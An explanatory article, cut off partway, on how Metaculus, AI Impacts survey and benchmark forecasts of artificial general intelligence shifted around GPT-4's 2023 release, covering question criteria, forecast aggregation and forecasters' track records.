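# How forecasts of artificial general intelligence changed around the release of GPT-4

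## Who was asked about the arrival of AGI, and when

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work that people can do. There is no agreed test for it, so forecasters have to choose a definition, and the date they predict depends heavily on that choice. Between 2022 and the end of 2023, the predicted dates in several well-known forecasts became much earlier. The obvious possible cause is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

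*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that machine learning researchers in mid-2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and that a similar group in October 2023 gave even odds by 2047. In the six years before, that date had moved by only one year. But on the forecasting website Metaculus, much of the change came before GPT-4. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how the forecast date for a modest version of AGI moved sharply closer around April 2022 and changed little after GPT-4. AI systems were also exceeding forecasts on specific tests before GPT-4 came out. By mid-2022 the best of them solved about half of a set of competition mathematics problems, while forecasters a year earlier had expected them to solve about one in eight.

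### Three groups of forecasters

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and enter forecasts on thousands of questions. Users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site combines them into a single running figure, the community prediction. Two of its questions concern AGI. The "weak AGI question" is about the first "weakly general" AI system, and the "full AGI question" has harder criteria, including robotics. A running figure is useful here because readers can date each change and look at what happened that week. But the group of forecasters changes over time, and by the end of 2023 neither question had an outcome against which to score their forecasts.

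AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) drew 738 responses, a rate of 17%, from people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at six venues and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The respondents were mostly different people each time. Alexander counts 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 who had also answered in 2016. A shift in the average answer may therefore mean that researchers changed their minds or that a different mix of researchers replied.

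The survey's main term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2060 and 2047 dates above refer to HLMI. AI Impacts also asked about occupations, using the term full automation of labor (FAOL). The two events sound nearly the same, but the dates given for FAOL were much later, 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 dates for HLMI and FAOL are about seventy years apart, which is a reason not to take any one of these dates literally.

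The remaining evidence comes from forecasts of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. In August 2021 a research group at Berkeley offered prizes on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters, for predicting the highest score that any eligible system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These forecasts could be checked against the actual scores on each date, but no forecast of AGI from this period could be checked that way by the end of 2023. However, a test score is very different from AGI, and someone who is good at forecasting one may not be good at forecasting the other.

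### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind forecasters predict benchmark scores for 2022 to 2025 |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | AI Impacts runs its second survey of researchers |
| July to October 2022 | Forecasters on Metaculus, on Hypermind and in a tournament on global risks make new predictions for two of the benchmarks |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT |
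| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts runs its third survey |

The second survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT appeared, and the third opened nearly seven months after GPT-4 was released. Grace and colleagues list other events from the period between the surveys, including the releases of Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely signed open letters on AI safety, and the first steps toward regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Comparing the two surveys therefore cannot separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effects of these other events.

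The benchmark forecasters, by contrast, all made their forecasts before GPT-4 was public. But OpenAI said when it announced the model that it had spent six months aligning it, which implies that the company already had the trained model by about September 2022, while the last of the new benchmark forecasts were still coming in. A few OpenAI employees and early testers could therefore have known scores that everyone else was trying to predict.

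### What GPT-4 was

GPT-4 is a large language model that accepts text and images and produces text. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of documents, then adjusted its behavior using human ratings of its answers. The first version of ChatGPT ran on its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI said the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation.

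GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on several exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, around the 90th percentile, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5, around the 10th. On the law school admission test, the score rose from about the 40th percentile to about the 88th, and on an advanced high school calculus exam it rose from 1, the lowest grade, to 4 out of 5. OpenAI did no special training for any of these exams. In *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, published on the day of release, Guzman (2023) highlighted the exam scores, including the bar exam result, and noted that key limitations remained.

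Such scores drew notice because most people know what a bar exam is but are unfamiliar with most AI benchmarks. A person who passes the bar can usually do many things the exam doesn't test, but it is much less safe to infer this about a machine. GPT-4's results were also uneven. It scored 2 out of 5 in English literature, no better than GPT-3.5, and ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Some exam questions had also appeared in its training data, so OpenAI ran each exam a second time without those questions and reported the lower score.

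Another part of the same document may have mattered as much to people who forecast AI. Before GPT-4's training was complete, OpenAI predicted how well the model would do on part of a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions were close, which showed that a developer could work out in advance how at least some abilities would grow with computing power. OpenAI added that other abilities remained hard to predict.

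### The two benchmarks

Most of what follows about benchmark forecasts concerns two tests, MATH and MMLU.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. The solver must produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list, and a computer can mark it by checking for an exact match. In one problem, roughly, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven. Many of the problems are far harder. The researchers gave 20 problems to each of six university students, with an hour to work and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

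Language models in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Extending that trend, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had 175 billion, or about 10¹¹. They concluded that real progress would probably need new algorithms. This was what was known when the first Hypermind forecasters made their predictions.

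*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents MMLU, a broad test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One question requires counting the whole numbers from 25 to 100, and another requires working out which damaged blood vessel caused a man's low calcium after thyroid surgery. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%, compared with almost nothing on MATH.

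Non-specialists hired online averaged 34.5% on MMLU. The researchers who hired them estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using top test takers' scores where they had them and educated guesses where they did not. The estimate is for a panel of specialists, each answering questions in their own field. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. By early 2023 the best published result was 75.2%, from a system tuned specifically for the benchmark. OpenAI then reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, which was given five worked examples per subject. That score is close to the panel's estimated level across the whole range of subjects, but only on multiple-choice questions.

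### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of AGI is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that AGI will have arrived by each future date. Forecasters usually summarize it with a few percentiles. The 10th percentile is the date by which they see a 10% chance that AGI will have arrived, and the 90th percentile is the date by which they see a 90% chance. Headlines nearly always quote the median, which is the 50th percentile.

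Suppose that a forecaster writes down three dates in 2022 and revises them a year later:

| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2030 | 2060 | 2120 |
| 2023 | 2029 | 2040 | 2100 |

Her median date for AGI is now twenty years earlier, but her 10% date is only one year earlier. She still thinks AGI is unlikely before 2030, but now considers it much more likely to arrive in the 2030s. If the probability rises evenly between those two dates, her first forecast implied a 23% chance of AGI by 2040, and her second puts it at 50%.

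A modest change in probability can also move a distant median by many years. In her first forecast, the probability rises by only about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2060, reaching 37% by 2050. Raising that figure to 50% would have moved her median ten years earlier. Thirteen points is a real change of opinion, but it sounds much smaller than "ten years sooner". The researchers' answers on HLMI show a milder form of the same pattern. According to Grace and colleagues, the median date moved by thirteen years between the two surveys, while the 10% date moved only from 2029 to 2027.

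How far to trust such probabilities depends on their calibration, meaning how closely they match how often things happen. If a forecaster gives many events a 90% chance, about 90% of them should occur. Likewise, if a forecaster gives a 10th and a 90th percentile for each of many test scores, about 80% of the true scores should fall between them. A single score outside its range does not prove the forecaster wrong, since about 20% should fall outside. If scores repeatedly miss the range, always on the same side, the forecaster most likely misjudged the pace of progress or was too sure of the estimates.

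## How Metaculus defines AGI and combines forecasts

Each of the two Metaculus questions defines AGI by four conditions, and forecasters predict when a single AI system will meet all of them. Metaculus compares such conditions to a legal contract, and its administrators settle questions by the written text whenever they can. To produce the published date, the site combines the forecasts, giving the newest much more weight than the oldest.

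### The weak AGI question

The weak AGI question opened in January 2020. Its text, as copied in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), lists four conditions that a typical college-educated person should easily meet.

The system must reliably pass a Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test must be of the type used to award the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. The system must also score at least 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, on a benchmark such as WinoGrande. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase.

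The system must reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. In 2016, that was a score of 600. The system must work from images of the exam pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams but may include any number of other mathematics problems. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play, using only the picture on the screen and the standard controls. Programs that learn by trial and error have long done poorly at this game because a player has to do many things right before scoring any points.

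One "unified" system has to do all this, so four specialist programs bundled together don't qualify. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or name the objects it sees in the game. The question closes when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers credibly state that it qualifies. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

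The web address of Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* still contains the phrase "artificial general intelligence", so the "weakly general" wording seems to have come later.

### The full AGI question

Metaculus opened the full AGI question in August 2020. It sets conditions that at least some people can meet, which is a higher bar than what a typical graduate finds easy. Manifold, a prediction market site, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with an older version of the text.

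The Turing test in this version lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio files as well as text. It is adversarial: the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and expose the machine. The system needs to pass only once, if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. It must also be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read.

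The other two conditions are benchmark scores. The system must average at least 90% on MMLU and, in the older text, score at least 75% on each of its tasks. The required average is slightly above the estimated level of a panel of specialists, so probably no single person could reach it. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, the system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems with the first program it writes.

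Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a copy from 26 February 2026, still requires a 90% average on MMLU but no longer requires at least 75% on each task. Forecasts made under the older text were therefore about a slightly harder event. Metaculus lets administrators clarify an open question, but they have to consider fairness to people who have already made forecasts. This edit probably changed few forecast dates, since MMLU was not the hardest of the four conditions.

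Because one system must meet every condition, neither question can close before its hardest condition is met. Suppose a forecaster expects robots to be able to assemble the model car in 2035 and the other conditions to be met sooner. A new language model that passes every written exam would change her date only if it also made her expect capable robots sooner.

### GPT-4 against the criteria

| Question | Condition | GPT-4 in March 2023 |
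|---|---|---|
| Weak | Loebner-type Turing test | No result from OpenAI |
| Weak | 90% on WinoGrande or similar | 87.5% |
| Weak | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, from page images, with fewer than ten SATs in training | About the 89th percentile, but not shown to meet the other terms |
| Weak | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge | No result from OpenAI |
| Full | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | Could not take it, since it did not accept audio |
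| Full | Assembly of a model car | No result from OpenAI |
| Full | 90% average on MMLU, at least 75% on each task | 86.4% average, with no score for each task |
| Full | 90% on interview-level APPS problems | No result from OpenAI |

OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4 a score of 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the required percentile. But OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them, not pictures of whole pages. It also did not disclose how many SAT exams were in the training data, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 met the limit of ten exams, even though OpenAI reran the test without questions seen in training.

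GPT-4 would probably have scored far below 90% on the APPS programming problems. The closest evidence comes from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems there, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

OpenAI's results did not show that GPT-4 fully met any of the eight conditions, though it was close on WinoGrande and MMLU and may have met the SAT condition. OpenAI had little reason to test how well the model could learn a 1980s video game, which was another of the conditions. Later in March 2023, researchers at Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Both Metaculus questions could still stay open, because the researchers judged GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks they had chosen themselves, while the questions require evidence on particular tasks.

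### Whether the questions are about AGI

Critics often object that forecasters on these questions are predicting when a system will meet the resolution criteria, which could happen long before or long after AGI arrives.

The detailed criteria could easily make the date too late. Developers train large models on huge collections of web text and are unlikely to count or disclose how many SAT exams these contain. A model far better than GPT-4 could fail to meet the weak question's criteria for that reason alone. In an adversarial Turing test, a judge can ask for something that chatbots normally refuse to do and identify the machine by its refusal. A system that could do all office work but not assemble a model car would not count as general under the full question, even though it would change the economy enormously.

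The date could also be too early, because a system might do all four tasks but little else. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* is a bet on whether the full question will close because of a system that the market's creator would not call AGI. Traders put the chance at 76%, but very few people had taken part.

The questions can be defended on the grounds that the four tasks are very different from one another, and a single system that could do all of them could probably do much else. With vaguer wording, two people could also give the same date while imagining different events. Nobody knows how many forecasters follow the text closely and how many go by the title.

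Even a detailed text leaves much room for interpretation, as the Loebner condition shows. Metaculus administrators have said they read it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post from two months after GPT-4's release, argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges in a Turing test took a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, for a human 73% of the time. According to Johnson, they correctly identified actual humans much less often. Whether such a test is hard enough to count is a matter of judgment. Metaculus resolved even a simpler question about the contest, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "ambiguous".

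The weak question was still open in February 2026. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a post by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, saying that only the Atari game remained. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-3 with the ambiguous sentences. But the question requires one system to pass every test, and GPT-3 can only have passed on an easier set of sentences than WinoGrande, since the much stronger GPT-4 fell short on that set. If Mollick is roughly right, the forecast is now mostly a guess about when someone will get a leading model to learn Montezuma's Revenge.

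This is a smaller problem than it sounds for comparing 2022 with 2023. A forecaster who read the question the same way in both years and moved her date ten years closer did become more optimistic about AI progress. The comparison fails only if forecasters also changed how they read the question, for instance by checking the criteria for the first time when GPT-4 came out.

### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

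On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is a weighted median of the forecasters' probabilities. A question about a date takes a few more steps:

1. Each forecaster enters a probability distribution over possible dates by adjusting one or more curves on the screen.
2. Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from oldest to newest, starting at 1.
3. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more.
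4. For every date, Metaculus takes the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. The community's median date is where this average reaches 50%.

Suppose 100 forecasters all put the chance of AGI at 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2045. Their median date is 2045. Then a new AI model comes out, and ten of them revise their forecasts.

| | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2045 |
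|---|---|---|---|
| The 90 older forecasts | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The 10 new forecasts | 50% | 63% | 73% |
| Average with equal weights | 32% | 42% | 52% |
| Average with Metaculus's weights | 39% | 50% | 60% |

Under Metaculus's formula, the ten newest forecasts carry about 43% of the weight, so the median moves five years, to 2040, even though the other 90 forecasters have not changed their minds. With equal weights, it would move about one year, to 2044. As a rule of thumb, a question with *N* forecasters needs about √N new forecasts for its median to change substantially, so 10 if there are 100 forecasters and about 40 if there are 1,600.

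The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. An old forecast keeps its influence for months if nobody submits a new one, but can lose most of it in a day if news prompts many people to forecast. Metaculus therefore encourages people who have not changed their minds to "reaffirm" their forecasts, so that those forecasts count as new.

This design makes the community prediction respond quickly to news. But the people who update first after a big release are probably those who follow AI most closely, and they may also be the most impressed by it. A sudden jump is therefore weak evidence of what the whole group thinks, though it becomes much better evidence if it lasts for months while many others update.

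The figure can also change without anyone changing their mind. In a simplified example from Metaculus, Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar joins the next day with 20%, and the prediction drops to 60%. The same can happen on the AGI questions when a new model attracts new forecasters. Most forecasters can also see the current community prediction before they enter their own, so their forecasts are not independent.

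### The record on AI questions

The Brier score, the standard measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

By April 2023, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.210 on 64 resolved AI questions, compared with 0.127 on all 1,735 resolved questions on the site. A forecaster would score 0.210 by always giving 54% to the outcome that happened. A simple rule based only on how often questions in the same categories had resolved "yes" scored 0.248 on AI questions and 0.247 overall. The community did much better than this rule overall, but only slightly better on AI questions.

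Metaculus used to compute a second figure, the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to users with better records. It scored 0.160 on the same AI questions, a clear improvement. But the AGI dates people usually quote come from the community prediction.

Metaculus also has a record on numerical questions, which are closer in form to the AGI questions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the most accurate. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, using the Metaculus prediction at the time each question closed. He used a logarithmic score, which is zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range and higher for one that concentrates it near the true value. The average score was 0.701,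 compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than an even spread.

Prieto found no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. This may mean that AI was improving faster on tests than in its effects on the world, though Prieto doubts that the evidence is strong enough. One computing question was about a ranking of supercomputers used mostly for work other than AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences take place.

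Other reviews reached similar conclusions about accuracy. Metaculus analyzed 152 AI questions and found that its forecasts were significantly better than chance, but less accurate than its average across all topics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with the 18 months of progress that followed. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on general questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

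The forecasters' errors on benchmarks are most relevant to the MMLU and APPS conditions, and much less relevant to the model car or the Turing test, so they don't show that the AGI dates were too late as well. All these records are also short. Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell with longer horizons, but he compared questions due in less than a year with questions due in about two years. In 2023, Metaculus had only eight resolved yes-or-no questions on which anyone could score a forecast made five years in advance.

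Forecasters improve partly by seeing how accurate they were, but on the AGI questions they may wait decades to find out. Metaculus gives the closing date of the full question as December 2199. Someone who enters a careless date may never get a bad score for it, and even careful forecasters have no string of earlier AGI forecasts to learn from. The record gives some reason to believe that Metaculus users can tell which way AI is moving over a year or two, but there is no comparable record for a median date twenty years away.

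## How the Metaculus dates moved

Between October 2021 and late March 2023, the median date on the weak AGI question moved about 22 years earlier, from 2047 to around the middle of 2025. Roughly 19 years of that shift came before ChatGPT was released. The full AGI date moved about 24 years earlier between early April 2022 and late March 2023, with about 17 years of the shift coming before ChatGPT's release.

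Most of the figures below come from people who wrote down the community's median when they saw it, so the record has gaps. "Years away" means the time from the day of the forecast to the median date.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI median | Years away | Full AGI median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | Question not yet open | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | 12 | About 2070 (later in 2020) | 50 |
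| October 2021 | 2047 | 26 | No dated figure | – |
| Early April 2022 | October 2042 | 20 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 | 9.8 | 2045 | 23 |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | 6.7 | June 2036 | 14 |
| September 2022 | No dated figure | – | July 2043 | 21 |
| 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT | 2028 | 6 | 2040 | 18 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | 4.9 | No dated figure | – |
| Early March 2023, just before GPT-4 | No dated figure | – | No dated figure | – |
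| 24 March 2023 | Around mid-2025 | Just over 2 | About 2033 | About 10 |
| About April 2023 | January 2026 | 2.8 | October 2031 | 8.5 |
| End of 2023 | No dated figure | – | No dated figure | – |

### The weak question, 2020 to 2022

The first figure, 2050, came from only about 20 forecasters, and by the spring of 2023 there were 747, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The date had dropped to 2032 by August 2020 and was still 2032 in November. It then moved later for about a year, peaking at 2047 in October 2021.

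Those figures come from comments under Leong's forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), which reported on 12 April 2022 that the date had just moved six years closer, to 2036. Six days later it was 2033. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) records the Metaculus date at several points. It was November 2032 at about 2 p.m. on 19 April, 14 June 2032 by 4:42 p.m. that day, and 30 January 2032 by the morning of 21 April. The next entry, on 19 June, gives 9 January 2029, about three years earlier. In early July the date was only a couple of months later than in June.

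The April drop looks less dramatic against the whole record because, as Alexander pointed out at the time, it mostly returned the date to where it had been in 2020. Forecasters put weak AGI about twelve years away in August 2020 and about ten years away on 20 April 2022. Only the further fall by June 2022 moved the date clearly outside its earlier range. The 2020 low probably deserves less weight, though, because far fewer people were forecasting then.

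The number of forecasters was also growing as the median date moved earlier. One commenter under Leong's post counted 284 forecasters a month earlier and 354 on 12 April, a rise of 25%, and asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones had arrived with earlier dates. We can't tell from the published median. Some existing forecasters certainly did change their dates. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), one wrote that he had forecast 2034 when the community forecast was 2042. He then moved to 2026 after DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could both chat and play Atari games.

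### The full question, 2020 to 2022

The full question opened only in August 2020, and its median that year was about 50 years away. There is no exact figure for late 2021, but forum users plotted the question's history in March 2023, and the writer Gwern pointed out an upside-down V. The date had drifted later throughout 2021, then started moving earlier in about December and continued steeply through 2022 and into 2023.

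Another commenter, dsj, thought the data were too noisy to place the turn in a particular month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 were for later dates than those made in late 2021. He saw one very steep step in early 2022, followed by a nearly flat or slowly falling line.

The dated figures partly fit each of the two descriptions. According to The Decoder, the full date was mid-2057 about a year before its article. That figure must be from before 12 April 2022, because the article pairs it with a weak date of October 2042, and the weak date was already 2036 by 12 April. The full date was 2045 by 20 April, and at one point in July it was 28 June 2036. A drop of about 21 years in little more than three months supports dsj's idea of a step, though the steepest part came in spring, well after the turn of the year.

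By September 2022 the full date was back at 30 July 2043, seven years later than in July. A five-year change in this median within one season was therefore not unusual, and comparing two single days can be misleading. The date fell by about three years from July 2022 to March 2023, but by about ten years if the comparison starts in September 2022.

Hadshar, who co-wrote a summary of the 2022 tournament on global risks with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded a weak date of 2028 and a full date of 2040 on 31 October 2022, the day the tournament's forecasters stopped updating their forecasts. A little earlier, one team in the tournament had noted that the full date was 2042 and had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", which agrees with a starting point of about 2057.

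Metaculus users already expected AGI unusually early before ChatGPT came out. The tournament's forecasters answered a question very close to the full AGI question, with the Atari game in place of the model car. Their median date was 2060 among some 33 superforecasters and 2046 among about two dozen experts. The Metaculus date was 2040, even though a robot that builds model cars is arguably harder to make than a program that learns a video game.

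### The snapshot of 24 March 2023

Ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that Metaculus predicted weak AGI in a little over two years and full AGI in about ten. He added that both dates are for when such a system becomes publicly known, which could be later than when it first exists.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter fitted a straight line to the full question's history. The median had been moving closer by about 5.5 years per calendar year, and if this continued, the predicted date and the current date would meet on 9 October 2025. When he fitted only the forecasts made since the start of 2022, the rate rose to 16 years per year and the meeting point moved to the end of October 2023. Both dates passed with the question still open. dsj remarked that the choice of model can determine the conclusion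 in advance. A drop in the forecast after a burst of news is no reason to expect another drop of the same size the next year.

Another commenter noticed that the dates were inconsistent. On a separate Metaculus question, the median forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 42.6 months. Counted from the middle of 2025, that interval puts superintelligence in about early 2029, roughly four years before the full AGI date, even though a superintelligent system should be able to do everything the full AGI question requires.

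Part of this mismatch could arise because, when two waiting times each have a small chance of being very long, the median of their total is usually longer than the sum of their medians. The questions also attract different people, and far fewer forecast on superintelligence. Still, four years is a large gap, which suggests that few forecasters check whether their answers to different AI questions are consistent.

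### How the fall divides between ChatGPT and GPT-4

| Period | Weak AGI median | Full AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| From the 2021 high (weak) or early April 2022 (full) to 31 October 2022 | About 19 years closer | About 17 years closer |
| 31 October 2022 to 24 March 2023 | About 3 years closer | About 7 years closer |
| 24 March to about April 2023 | About half a year later | 1 or 2 years closer |

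The middle row covers both releases, and the change it shows can only partly be split between shorter periods. Nine days after ChatGPT came out, the weak date was October 2027, so it had moved by about a year at most since the end of October. It then moved a little over two years closer by 24 March. No dated figure shows how much of that second move came before GPT-4's release on 14 March. Alexander reports that the weak date changed little after GPT-4, which implies that most of the move came before.

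The median for the full question stood at 13 March 2038 at some point after September 2022, probably during that winter. If so, it had moved by only about two of the seven years by then, and the other five came either later in the winter or right after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 may therefore have moved the full date more than the weak date, but these figures alone are not enough to tell.

On the weak question, more than half of the fall came before the public had used ChatGPT or GPT-4, but the exact share also depends on the starting point. Measured from the high of 2047, about six-sevenths of the fall came before ChatGPT. Measured from the low of 2032 in August 2020, the date fell by only about seven years, four of them before ChatGPT.

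### Earlier dates and narrower ranges

The medians leave out a large change in how sure the forecasters were. Gaensbauer (2022), in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, asked people who expected AGI soon to give actual numbers. One reply, from 20 April 2022, listed quartiles for both questions. Metaculus showed the following dates for the same quartiles in mid-2026:

| Chance that the system has arrived | Weak, April 2022 | Weak, mid-2026 | Full, April 2022 | Full, mid-2026 |
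|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2026 | September 2026 | 2032 | March 2028 |
| 50% | 2032 | September 2027 | 2045 | November 2030 |
| 75% | 2044 | November 2029 | 2067 | October 2036 |

On the weak question, the 25% date hardly moved in four years, while the 75% date became about 14 years earlier. On the full question, the 25% date became about four years earlier and the 75% date about 31 years earlier. Much of the change in the medians thus came from forecasters giving up on the possibility that AGI was many decades away. Those who already thought in 2022 that weak AGI could arrive by 2026 could not make their dates much earlier.

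The middle half of the distribution for full AGI narrowed from 35 years in April 2022 to less than nine by mid-2026, which also makes the newer forecasts easier to prove wrong.

### From 2024 to 2026

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI median | Years away | Full AGI median | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 (on the 21st) | 2.0 | 2031 | 6 or 7 |
| 22 February 2025 | No dated figure | – | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 |
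| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 | 2033 | 8 |
| 26 February 2026 | No dated figure | – | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | 2.1 | August 2032 | 6.4 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | Just over 1 | 8 November 2030 | Over 4 |

The forecast date for full AGI changed little between the spring of 2023 and December 2024, when forecasters gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. By 22 February 2025 the median on Metaculus was 4 April 2030. The date had moved to 2033 by July 2025, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an overview of expert forecasts, and a copy of the question on Longterm Wiki still showed April 2033 in February 2026.

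*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from 2025, cites this slip from 2030 to 2033 as a case of forecasters postponing a prediction that was not coming true. But a 2030 date for full AGI could not yet have failed in 2025. The date later moved earlier again, to August 2032 by 20 March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki, and to November 2030 by mid-2026. The lengthening in 2025 was smaller than the swing between July and September 2022.

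The weak date has a different history. The March 2023 forecast put even odds on weak AGI by about the middle of 2025, but no system had met the conditions by then, and the forecast had moved later. In late December 2024, the Metaculus date was 11 December 2026. Nine days later it was two months earlier, but by July 2025 it had moved to 2 May 2027. In March 2026 it was 11 April 2028, the latest date in the record since 2022. That was a little over two years away, about as far off as the forecast had been at the time of Leong's post three years before.

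One missed median is only weak evidence that the forecast of March 2023 was too early. Suppose a forecaster thinks that weak AGI has about a 29% chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already. Until it arrives, her median will always be two years away, so she will push the date back by a year every year without changing her mind. At the outset, she would also have put the chance of waiting more than three years at about 35%.

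If, as Mollick thought, only the Atari game was left, the wait is also a poor measure of how fast AI was improving. Some people had anticipated this problem. The Metaculus date was 18 October 2025 when the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. One trader bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement that a single system pass every test, even though that market depended on agreement among industry experts and not on the Metaculus conditions.

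Between March 2023 and mid-2026, the weak date moved about two years later and the full date about two years earlier. The gap between them had already shrunk from 13 years in April 2022 to about eight in March 2023. By mid-2026, Metaculus users expected the robot and the expert-level test scores just over three years after the Atari game.

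## What machine learning researchers answered in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers only twice in this period, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, whereas Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time. Between the two surveys, the median date moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (FAOL). Both medians come from averaging many respondents' probability curves, and the averaging has a large effect on the dates.

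### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Another team was planning to survey the same people, so the two teams divided the names at random. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers and got 738 replies, some incomplete.

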